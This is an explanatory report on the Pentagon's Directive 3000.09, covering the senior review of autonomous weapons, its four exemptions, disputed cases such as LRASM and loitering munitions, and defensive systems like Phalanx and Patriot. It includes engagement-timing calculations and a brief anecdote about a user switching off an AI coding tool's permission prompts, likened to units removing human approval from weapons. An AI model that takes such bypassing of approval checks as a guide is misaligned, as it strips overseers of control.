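# Exemptions and waivers from the Pentagon's senior review of autonomous weapons

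## What the senior review is and who conducts it

Every weapon that the US Department of Defense buys must get through testing, an acquisition process with several layers of management, and a legal review. Some weapons that can pick out and attack targets on their own must also pass a senior review. Three of the department's highest officials must approve the weapon before its formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops may use it in operations. Garamone (2023) described this review as "something more" than the checks that any weapon faces in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, an article for the department's own news service.

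The rule is part of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The first version dates from November 2012, and Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved its replacement on 25 January 2023. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text again. The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025. In this report, "the directive" without a year means the 2023 text.

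Many autonomous weapons never go through the senior review. The directive exempts four kinds of use, does not apply at all to some categories, such as mines, and lets the Deputy Secretary waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Whether these exceptions defeat the rule depends a good deal on what counts as an autonomous weapon and which requirements an exempt weapon avoids.

### Who selects the target

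The directive classifies weapons by whether a human or the weapon selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the software is. An article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, compares a toaster with a mine. Both run without a human once activated, and both use simple mechanical switches, but their risks are very different. Calling a machine "autonomous" therefore means little without naming the task, which here is selecting and engaging (attacking) targets.

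An autonomous weapon system is one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Such weapons are older than the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) classes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

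Operator-supervised autonomous weapons select and engage targets without being told which ones, but they are designed to let an operator step in and stop an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. The standard military example is the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects Navy ships. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes how a sailor normally controls the gun directly and switches it to an automatic mode when more missiles or aircraft are coming in than a person can track.

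A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets that a person has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives "fire and forget" guided missiles as the typical case. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator must keep the decision about which individual targets, or which "specific target groups", the weapon attacks. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that searches for any tank of a given model is autonomous, because a model of tank is not such a group. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, considers the definition of this term the most significant clarification in the 2023 text (*NOTEWORTHY*, 2023). The term had caused considerable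 confusion, and it determines how much a weapon may do by itself and still count as semi-autonomous.

People often describe these categories in terms of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, as does the Congressional Research Service. Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, would rather drop this language. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and he writes that the drafters left it out on purpose. The directive instead requires that a weapon's design allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. On his account, a commander who authorizes a mission and an operator who launches the missile have both exercised judgment, even if neither can call the missile back. A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, describes "appropriate" as a flexible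 term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. This makes the standard easy to apply to very different machines, but the result depends heavily on who decides what is appropriate.

### The two approvals

Before formal development, the approvers are the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two Under Secretaries of Defense, one for Policy and one for Research and Engineering. Before fielding, the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. All three officials must approve at each stage.

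For the biggest programs, formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision that moves a program from early technology work into engineering the real product. For other programs, it begins after the preliminary design review, when engineers have settled the basic design. Fielding means making a weapon, whether a full program or a prototype, available for operational use rather than for tests, exercises or experiments. Research, prototyping and experiments before the first approval do not require the senior review. Horowitz lists the belief that they do among the myths that slow the Pentagon down.

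The reviewers change between stages because the officials have different jobs. The process starts when the part of the Pentagon that wants the weapon sends a request to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which is under the Under Secretary for Policy. That Under Secretary also oversees policy on autonomous weapons, issues guidance on applying the directive, and supervises a working group that advises the reviewers. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is responsible for the standards of developmental testing, including minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and so has the most to contribute while the weapon is still a design. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment is responsible for the buying system and must ensure that its rules require programs to document any finding that a weapon is exempt. The Vice Chairman is the only serving military officer of the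 four. The directive gives the Vice Chairman no duty except the review; the Chairman is responsible for assessing military requirements and writing joint doctrine.

Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the same three officials conducted the review at both stages: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon split the acquisition post in two in 2018, so, as Scharre explains, the 2023 version had to divide its duties between the successors. The 2023 version also moved the military vote from the Chairman to the Vice Chairman.

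The reviewers verify seven things at each stage. The lists overlap without being identical.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Equipment, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed them to do so, and to follow the law of war |
| Time and area | The weapon completes an attack within the time and area its commanders intend, or else stops or goes back to the operator | No separate item |
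| Risk to non-targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for this risk | No separate item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety, anti-tamper and cyber protections are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess the weapon under realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
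| Training | No separate item | Operators and commanders have adequate training and doctrine, and use them |
| Controls | No separate item | Trained operators can readily understand the controls and switch functions on and off |
| AI principles (only for weapons with AI) | Plans exist for meeting them | The use of AI in the weapon meets them |
| Legal review | Preliminary review complete | Review complete |

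The Pentagon adopted five AI principles in February 2020: its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The 2012 text had five items for the first stage and six for the second. The 2023 version added the AI principles to both lists and risk to non-targets to the first. It also extended the old limit on time to cover area, and added both limits to the general policy for all autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Scharre takes this to mean that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons without bounds in time and geography. Some of the other changes loosen the requirements. He points out that under the general policy, testing and training once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as it should, and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. Under a new definition,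 minimizing failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission.

Horowitz calls the senior review a simple checklist of existing rules that any decent weapon should pass. If he is right, the review adds few new standards. It mainly adds a second set of judges, three people outside the military service that wants the weapon, any of whom can refuse. That may matter a great deal when a standard is as open to interpretation as "appropriate". There is little public record of the review, though. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, cites a 2019 report to Congress according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it, and she had found no evidence of a change by March 2023.

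### The four exemptions

Paragraph 1.2.d of the directive lifts the senior review from four kinds of weapon use:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are meant to function as autonomous weapons.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they defend bases with people in them, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, by engaging equipment in attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers for people to handle one by one.
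3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons are exempt when they engage equipment in order to defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles or vessels.
4. Autonomous weapons are exempt when they apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

These exemptions depend on a weapon's intended use. They cover weapons "intended to be used in the manner described", so the same gun can be exempt in one role and need two senior approvals in another. The directive makes the combatant commanders (the generals and admirals who run operations) responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exempt roles without specific approval.

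Even the first exemption, which looks like a description of hardware, depends heavily on how a weapon's owners intend to use it. Just Security discusses the Altius drones of the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone with an operator supervising. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Choosing to leave that decision to a person can therefore make a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. But outsiders can examine a machine's abilities more easily than its owners' intentions.

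People most often misread the list of exemptions as a list of what the military may do, with everything else forbidden. The 2012 wording encouraged this reading by stating that certain weapons "may be used" for certain purposes. Horowitz told Defense One (2023) that the drafters wanted the list to be "clearly a list of exemptions to the senior review process", and both he and Kahn stress that the directive bans no type of weapon. Even Scharre still uses the language of permission in his notes on the new text, writing that the second exemption "authorizes" supervised weapons that target objects.

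A weapon that attacks only equipment, which the military calls "materiel", is not automatically exempt. Three of the four exemptions require materiel targets, but the second and third also require that an operator supervise the weapon and that the weapon be defending something. The fourth also requires that the weapon use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force. A drone that hunts for parked trucks and blows them up meets none of these descriptions, even if every truck is empty. The first exemption has no materiel condition, so a missile that an operator aims at a group of soldiers can qualify.

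The Congressional Research Service makes a different mistake when it describes the senior review as a requirement for "covered autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", because the directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons. The phrase may be left over from 2012, when the rule on approvals mentioned semi-autonomous weapons that fell outside the exempt uses.

### A ground robot on the flow chart

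The directive includes a one-page flow chart, which Scharre found very helpful, for deciding whether a weapon needs the senior review. To see how the chart works, suppose the Army wants a tracked robot with a cannon. A unit sends the robot ahead into a valley, where it searches for vehicles with its cameras, identifies the enemy's, and fires on them. No soldier picks the individual vehicles, but an operator watches a video feed and can stop the robot at any moment.

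The chart starts when somebody proposes an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, or a modification of an existing one, for formal development or fielding. The first question is whether the weapon is covered by an earlier senior approval, because it does not differ substantially from what the officials approved, or is intended only for semi-autonomous use. The robot meets neither condition, because it is new and selects its own targets.

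The next exemption is for defending people. The robot meets most of the requirements because it is operator-supervised and fires at equipment. But it is looking for vehicles to destroy, not protecting a base or a crewed vehicle from a sudden or massive attack, so again it does not qualify. The exemption after that covers the defense of drones and other uncrewed vehicles, and the robot has none to protect. The last exemption is for weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, which excludes the robot because it has a cannon.

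Four "no" answers on the chart lead to the senior review. If the three officials approve, the Army may begin formal development under the ordinary acquisition rules. If they do not, the chart ends in the instruction "Do not develop or field the system." An approved robot needs a second review before fielding, because approval to develop a weapon does not include approval to use it. The robot might have difficulty passing. Horowitz considers an autonomous tank probably one of the hardest things to build and test, because it could meet such varied situations and targets, and he expects such a machine to have a narrow mission and a large degree of human oversight.

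Small changes to the plan can change whether the robot needs senior review. If a soldier selects each vehicle on a screen, and the robot has no other mode of attack, it is semi-autonomous and leaves the chart at the first question. If the designers leave in a second mode in which it is meant to select vehicles itself, it continues to the next question. If the Army intends the robot only to guard a convoy of driverless supply trucks against attacking vehicles, and the operator can still stop it, the third exemption appears to apply and it needs no senior review. The cannon, cameras and software could be identical to those of the robot in the valley. The presence of people inside the target vehicles doesn't change this result either, at least as Scharre reads "materiel", because his examples of permissible objects include aircraft and vehicles, many of which have crews.

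### Duties that exempt weapons keep

An exempt weapon skips review by the three officials, but most of the other requirements still apply. Its designers must allow for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commanders intend, and if it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Whichever acquisition route is used, the service that develops the weapon must test its hardware and software under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after later changes. The service must also train the operators, provide controls they can understand, protect the weapon against tampering and hacking, and arrange a legal review. Anyone who uses the weapon or orders its use must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. If the weapon contains AI, the five AI principles also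 apply.

The Pentagon's announcement of the new text, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, highlighted four requirements: human judgment, lawful and careful use, demonstrated performance, and the AI principles. The senior review was not among them, and all four also apply to weapons exempt from it. This fits Horowitz's argument for exempting defensive and non-lethal weapons, which is that existing processes are enough to make them safe.

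The overlap is only partial, however. The directive requires a legal review either way, but it requires the Pentagon's General Counsel to take part only when the weapon is under senior review. Likewise, only the criteria for the senior review require someone to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to non-targets. For exempt weapons, the general rules on testing and on avoiding unintended attacks cover some of the same ground.

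## Homing missiles and loitering munitions: the semi-autonomous exemption

The first exemption, paragraph 1.2.d.(1), is the only one of the four that lets a weapon attack people without the senior review. It covers lethal and non-lethal force, in both attack and defense. A weapon qualifies if an operator selects its targets and it has no mode intended to let it select them itself. Horowitz describes semi-autonomous weapons as roughly like today's precision-guided weapons, so this exemption probably covers most of the guided weapons the Pentagon buys. No revised text was public by early December 2026, and the 2023 wording still applies.

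### The decision that an operator must keep

In an exempt weapon, software may handle every step of an attack except selecting the target. An operator who has selected a formation of vehicles can let the weapon hit the most dangerous one first. Software may also choose which potential targets to show the operator. The directive sets no minimum time that the operator must spend on the choice.

An operator can also select a target before the weapon has detected anything and then send the weapon to search for it, as Gubrud (2015), a critic of autonomous weapons, pointed out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He complained that the 2012 text barely defined target selection, calling it the "determination" that a target is to be engaged without explaining whether an operator could specify the target by name, type, location or behavior.

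The 2023 text arguably made this definition less clear by describing selection as the "identification" of a target "for engagement" rather than a determination. A determination is a decision, whereas the directive allows software to identify potential targets. The words "for engagement" presumably still refer to the human decision, since otherwise much of the permitted software would count as selecting targets.

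### A missile that locks on after launch

Some missiles lock on to a target before they leave the aircraft, so the pilot knows what they will attack. The harder case is a missile whose target is beyond its seeker's range at launch. The crew picks a target using radar or other information and fires toward where it should be. The missile switches on its seeker after flying most of the way and attacks what it finds.

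A homing missile's "acquisition basket" is the area its seeker can search when it activates. The Department of Defense counts the missile as semi-autonomous if its users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the basket contains only targets an operator has selected. The classification therefore depends largely on how the missile is used. A simple seeker cannot distinguish the aircraft that the pilot selected from a similar one nearby. If a crew fired the same missile into a patch of sky where an enemy might be, nobody would have selected a target, so the missile would be working as an autonomous weapon.

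In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Schneider, Horowitz described an ordinary case. A pilot believes there is an enemy radar ahead and fires a radar-homing missile. No human supervises or controls the missile after launch, and the radar might turn out to be on the roof of a school or hospital. Horowitz said militaries have used such weapons since the 1980s and that they are generally more accurate than earlier weapons. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, traces the basic idea in American service back further, to a torpedo called Fido, which first saw combat in May 1943 and found German submarines by their sound.

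Horowitz has also imagined a future air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to search for its target after communications have failed. He sees the smarter seeker as the only difference between it and the AIM-120, an existing missile. His argument that the commander and the operator have both exercised judgment applies equally well to both missiles, but whether the new missile is exempt depends on what the operator selected. If the operator chose a particular flight of enemy aircraft, the better seeker only makes mistakes less likely. If the operator told the missile to find any enemy fighter, it is autonomous.

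### Switchblade and Harpy

A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead. It can circle while it or its operator looks for a target, and it destroys itself in the attack. The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is an easy case for the exemption. According to Just Security, operators largely piloted the earlier versions by hand and gave up control only for the final dive. The munition's guidance could keep pursuing a selected target if the radio link failed. A person has seen and chosen the target, and the software only completes the attack.

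Israel's Harpy is also a loitering munition, but it searches for transmitting radars and dives onto one. The end of its attack closely resembles that of the pilot's radar-homing missile. However, the pilot starts with a particular radar, while Harpy's crew can launch it knowing only an area where radars might be. "Enemy radars" is a general class of target, so no operator has made the selection that the exemption requires.

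The other exemptions would not cover Harpy, because it uses explosive force and searches for radars to attack instead of defending a base, ship or drone. Letting an operator call off the attack wouldn't change this, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defense. The Pentagon would therefore need both senior approvals to develop and field Harpy. A promise to launch it only at known radars would not exempt it if it still had a search mode that somebody intended to use.

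Outsiders often cannot tell which of these two cases a real drone resembles. The Turkish company STM says a human operator carries out precision strikes with its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded the drone had been fully autonomous, which STM disputes.

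### How specific is a "specific target group"?

The 2012 directive allowed operators to select "specific target groups" but never defined the term. One could therefore argue that all the tanks of one model in a district were a specific group, and that a weapon that searched for them was semi-autonomous. The 2023 definition rules this out. Its examples of a group are a particular formation of tanks, a particular flight of aircraft and a particular flotilla of vessels.

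If reconnaissance finds a column of tanks on a road, an operator can order a munition to attack that column, and the munition remains exempt even if it chooses which tank to hit. If the operator orders it to find any tank of the same model, it needs the senior review. Horowitz gave Schneider an example of the second kind, a munition that flies to an area and checks images until it recognizes a Russian tank and destroys it. Both munitions could use the same camera and image-recognition software.

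The definition does not specify how long targets continue to count as a group. A Just Security article gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The article describes it as unclear whether the drones may then search for the individual tanks, even within the original area, and suggests that doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

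Whether the drone swarm counts as semi-autonomous should probably depend on whether the drones can tell which tanks belonged to the formation. If they have tracked each tank since the operator's decision, they are attacking what the operator selected. If they can only recognize the model, they are attacking by type, which the definition excludes. The directive's general limits on time and area do not distinguish these cases, because the tanks may still be well within both. Just Security wants the Pentagon to add such cases to the definition, partly because it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for an unlawful attack by the swarm.

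An operator's selection is easier to identify when the target is a fixed place. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb sent quadcopter drones against airfields deep inside Russia. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their paths after losing the radio signal, recognize and rank targets, and detonate on impact. Because an airfield stays in place, it is fairly clear what the operators had selected. A similar American drone could use all of this software and still be exempt.

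### The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile

The best-known dispute about the exemption concerns the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which American aircraft carry for use against enemy warships. The Pentagon's research agency DARPA (2013) announced the missile's first prototype launch as part of a program to build an "autonomous" missile, but later called it "semi-autonomous" on a program page. In December 2013, Gubrud asked officials whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, which would have made it subject to senior review, and got no answer. The New York Times reporter John Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

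The change of label is weak evidence that anyone bent the rules, because engineers use "autonomous" loosely and it could refer to a missile that navigates without satellites. The missile's behavior is better evidence. According to Gubrud's account, drawn from a video by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the missile flies around unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack among several, and plans its final approach, all without contact with a human.

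The case for exempting the LRASM is that a person has already chosen the ship it will strike. Forces News, a British military news service, reports that naval personnel tell the missile where the enemy fleet is and which ship to hit. NAVAIR's *Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM)*, the Navy's own description, is less definite about the human's role. It says that "semi-autonomous guidance algorithms" allow the missile to find specific targets from less precise information about their location. On either account, the missile finds a target but does not choose it. The 2023 definition strengthens this case because it gives a particular flotilla as an example of a group that an operator may select.

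Gubrud replies that the human selects only an idea of a target, and the missile decides whether the ship it meets is the enemy cruiser or a cruise liner. The missile's sensors collect radar and infrared signals, which vary with the viewing angle, the weather and the enemy's countermeasures. Software compares these signals with a database and scores the match. The designers must set the threshold for attack below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything, so it may identify the wrong ship as its target.

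Scharre and Horowitz answered Gubrud that the definition should focus on what a human has decided to attack, and they preferred not to use the word "decision" for what the weapon does. They argued that if homing weapons such as a German torpedo from the Second World War counted as autonomous, the debate would be about something that had existed for decades. Gubrud still disagreed, writing that even the Terminator might qualify as semi-autonomous if a human only has to name the target.

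He is right that the missile makes a decision that could kill the wrong people. But the directive explicitly lets software identify targets, so that decision does not show that the Pentagon misclassified the missile. He disagrees with the category itself. He would call any weapon autonomous if it can complete an attack without further human input, and would then list the older kinds that a treaty should allow. This test would be clearer, but if the directive adopted it, ordinary homing missiles would have to go through the senior review unless the Pentagon wrote a new exemption for them.

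The semi-autonomous classification may become harder to defend as the missile's range grows. *Navy asks Lockheed Martin for artificial intelligence (AI) to double the range*, a report in the trade publication Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes a C-3 variant that can fly nearly 1,000 miles, compared with 200 to 300 for the C-1, and that uses machine learning to tell targets apart and coordinate attacks. At 550 miles per hour, the missile would take almost two hours to fly 1,000 miles, and a ship traveling at 30 knots can move about 60 miles in that time. Unless the missile receives updates on the way, it must search a much larger area, with more ships in it, for the one the operator selected. The operator could still choose as specific a target as before, but hitting that target would depend more on the software.

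### When the radio link fails

The 2023 version of the exemption leaves out a 2012 rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. The rule required designers to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and attack anything an authorized operator had not already selected.

This matters much more now than it did in 2012, because jamming is routine in Ukraine. CSIS describes the link to the operator as the critical weakness of today's drones, most of which fall or drift off course without it. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons can cover the last kilometer on their own after jamming, sometimes using a library of permitted targets.

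A jammed drone with such a library could continue toward the vehicle its pilot had picked, which both versions of the directive allow in an exempt weapon, or it could attack the first vehicle that matched its library. The 2012 rule clearly excluded the second behavior. Under the 2023 text, if the designers intend the drone to behave this way, it has an autonomous mode and loses the exemption, so the deletion probably changes little for planned behavior.

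The change matters more for unplanned behavior, such as when faulty tracking software makes a jammed drone switch from the selected truck to another one. The old rule specifically required a design that prevented this, so testers could cut the link and see what the drone did. The new exemption depends on the weapon's intended modes, which don't include this one. The drone would still have to meet the general requirements to stop or ask the operator when it cannot complete an attack as intended, and to minimize failures, including those caused by jamming. But the directive allows an acceptable level of failure, so this standard is less strict than the old rule.

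The drafters may have thought the old rule redundant. On the day of the release, Horowitz, then director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the new text "not a major policy change" and said one aim was to clarify the language (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deletion attracted little attention. Scharre commented on the new wording of the same paragraph without mentioning the deletion. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, compared the two versions and objected that the Pentagon had removed several references to "control", but did not discuss this rule in its main text.

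Russia's V2U drone is an example of what the old rule excluded. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. How well it does so is uncertain. CSIS writes in one place that nobody has yet fielded a drone that is truly autonomous from start to finish, although Russia has come closest, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. A drone that worked as Ukrainian intelligence described would need the senior review under either version of the directive.

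### Weapons that could select targets but are not supposed to

The exemption's requirement that a semi-autonomous weapon have no additional autonomous mode appears redundant. By definition, a semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected, so a weapon that also had an autonomous mode would not qualify as one.

Under this condition, a weapon that also has an autonomous mode does not count as semi-autonomous just because someone uses it in its semi-autonomous mode. The 2023 text requires approval for weapons with both kinds of mode, unless another exemption applies. The 2012 text could be read as exempting them, because it covered platforms and munitions that "function as" semi-autonomous weapons. Scharre welcomes the change as a clarification and gives the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot as examples of weapons whose modes vary in autonomy.

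Neither the definition nor the condition addresses a weapon that could select targets but that nobody intends to use that way. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that "can" select and engage targets, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. A drone that has software for selecting targets, but whose operators always choose the target themselves, fits both definitions. The exemption goes by intended use, so it treats the drone as semi-autonomous.

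The exemption does not specify whether the manufacturer's or the military's intention determines if a weapon is semi-autonomous, and the two may differ. Anduril has marketed its Altius drones with an operator "on the loop" and promoted teams of such systems under one person, but users reportedly run Altius as a semi-autonomous weapon. If the military's intention is enough, a weapon with all the technology needed to choose its own targets can avoid the senior review because its operators have instructions to choose them instead.

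The Pentagon can reasonably reply that these instructions are backed by other requirements. The military services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment, and must periodically review tactics and doctrine. Combatant commanders must keep weapons within the exempt roles and use each one in keeping with its testing, training and approval as semi-autonomous. A rule based on capability alone would also be hard to write without covering many of the homing missiles that militaries have used for decades.

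These safeguards are easier to trust when the weapon cannot function without a person. An early Switchblade could not choose a target without its pilot. Gubrud argued that if a weapon needs only a person's approval, someone could readily remove that requirement. Schneider compared this to his own use of an AI coding tool that kept prompting him for permission to act. He grew tired of pressing a key to approve each request and found a setting that stopped the prompts. A unit whose drones are losing their links to jamming would have a much stronger reason to do the same. That would violate the directive, but the unit's own commanders would have to notice and stop it, because no one outside the service had to approve the weapon before it was fielded.

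### Software that picks targets for people

The exemption depends on whether an operator makes a choice just before a munition attacks. Bondar and Mande argue in their CSIS report that the more important choice increasingly happens earlier, in the software that directs many weapons at once. A single strike with a small Ukrainian or Russian drone can take three to six people, including a pilot, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who approves the attack. Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month, of around 400 types, and coordinates them through a system called Delta. The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, intelligence and targeting software that the Pentagon made a formal program in March 2026.

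Such software can combine information from many sensors, assign targets, and determine when to strike. Bondar and Mande therefore want the directive to define an autonomous weapon as any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands one. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarizes them as arguing that the software is already selecting and engaging targets "in the functional sense". The CSIS report says only that it expects the software to do this without an operator soon, and this difference matters for the exemption.

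The existing directive would already cover part of the problem if no person were involved. It defines an operator as a person, so a target that software chose for a homing munition would not count as selected by an operator. But the directive applies only to weapons, and it is less clear whether the software would count as part of the weapon. The CSIS definition would remove this doubt.

More commonly, software nominates a target, a person approves it, and a munition homes in on it. The munition is exempt because the directive allows software to bring potential targets to an operator's attention. The CSIS definition would not change this, since it still refers to engaging targets without further human intervention. The report also proposes more broadly that the directive cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include the nominating software, but the Pentagon would still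 have to decide whether the software needed the senior review.

Horowitz thinks this kind of software deserves more worry than autonomous drones, although he is thinking of senior commanders more than drone crews. He told Schneider that Maven may give commanders increasingly specific recommendations, and that people tend to trust algorithms more than their reliability justifies. But he would keep "decision support" separate from autonomous weapons. In his view, the law of war and the Pentagon's rules on the use of force keep people involved in decisions to attack, while the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons.

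That separation is sensible if the person who approves a target really examines it, but the exemption has no test for whether they do. An operator who studies an image for ten minutes and one who accepts a nomination after two seconds both count as having selected the target. The only basis for treating them differently is the general requirement of "appropriate" human judgment.

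## Phalanx and Patriot: defending crewed ships and bases

The second exemption, paragraph 1.2.d.(2), covers weapons that select their own targets to defend people. It dates from 2012, when the US military had already relied on such weapons for decades. The Phalanx gun and the Aegis combat system protect Navy ships, and the Army's Patriot missiles protect bases and troops. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says each of the three can select and engage targets by itself under defined conditions.

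The directive does not explain why these defenses are exempt from the senior review. ICRAC, a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, presumed in its commentary *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the drafters had missile and projectile interceptors in mind. The clause's reference to "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning very fast or very large ones, supports that guess, because waiting for a person during either kind of attack can mean losing the ship.

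### How many seconds a crew has

An anti-ship missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's horizon until late in its flight. A radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometers, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in meters. For a radar 20 meters above the water and a missile at 5 meters, that is about 28 kilometers. The table shows how long the missile then takes to reach the ship at two illustrative speeds, one just below the speed of sound and one about twice that speed.

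| Distance from the ship | At 300 meters per second | At 700 meters per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 km (the radar horizon) | 93 seconds | 40 seconds |
| 10 km (if waves or jamming delay detection) | 33 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 2 km (close enough for a last-ditch gun) | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |

The crew cannot spend all of this time deciding. The radar needs a few seconds to confirm that the object is real and determine where it is going, and an interceptor needs time to fly out. If these steps take 20 seconds, a crew that detects the slower missile at the horizon has 73 seconds to decide. It has 20 seconds against the faster missile, or none if it detects that missile only at 10 kilometers.

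Salvos make this worse. If an operator needs ten seconds to examine each target, they can examine seven slow missiles in 73 seconds, but only two fast ones in 20 seconds. Any others would arrive before the operator could examine them.

Ballistic missiles usually leave somewhat more time. Class slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give a total flight time of six to seven minutes for Iraq's Al Hussein missile and three to four minutes for its Al Samoud. A Patriot crew has only the time that remains after its radar detects the missile. According to the slides, failing to fire could result in thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people, which implies that a crew in doubt should fire.

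*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, describes how a Patriot system missed a Scud missile in 1991 because of a timing error in its software. The Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers.

John Hawley, a leading critic of Patriot's automation, accepts the case for some automatic defenses. He is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and repeatedly warned against relying on its automatic mode. But he also writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a saturation attack by ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who had to take part in every engagement.

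### What the exemption requires

The exemption has five conditions, and a weapon's intended use must meet all of them.

To be exempt, a weapon must have an operator who supervises it and can stop its attacks. A Phalanx with a sailor at its controls qualifies, but a gun that soldiers leave running at a remote outpost with no way to stop it does not. The directive sets no minimum amount of time that the operator must have to intervene.

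The targets must be materiel, such as incoming missiles. A gun that detected and shot soldiers rushing a base's fence would need the senior review, even if the assault were sudden.

The weapon must be used for "local defense", which the directive does not define. A destroyer that shoots down a missile heading for it clearly meets this condition. If the same destroyer automatically attacked the truck that had launched the missile, it would be striking back rather than intercepting an attack. It can be harder to tell whether Patriot qualifies. The clause for land bases covers only "static defense of installations", but one Patriot battery's main job in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was to protect ground troops. The clause presumably covers troops in a camp but probably not troops on the move.

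The attack must be either time-critical or a saturation attack, so the clause covers a single fast missile as well as a hundred slow drones. A surveillance drone that circles a base for an hour is neither, but the base could still shoot it down without this exemption because an operator would have time to select it as a target.

Finally, the installation or platform must have people on it. A crewed frigate or an occupied barracks qualifies, but an unattended fuel depot does not. Uncrewed ships did not qualify in 2012 either, though a separate exemption has covered them since 2023.

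Even officials responsible for defending bases have misunderstood these rules. In February 2021, Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that existing policy required a human to authorize an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong". The 2012 text already allowed a supervised automatic weapon to defend an occupied base against a drone swarm without the senior review.

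### What operators can still stop

Phalanx carries its own radar. In automatic mode it searches for incoming objects, works out which threaten the ship, aims, fires, and checks whether the target is still coming. A sailor can make it hold fire or take it out of automatic mode. But with a target two kilometers away, the sailor has three to seven seconds to notice a mistake and react. The more useful decision comes earlier, when the crew chooses whether to turn on automatic mode and makes sure no friendly aircraft are nearby.

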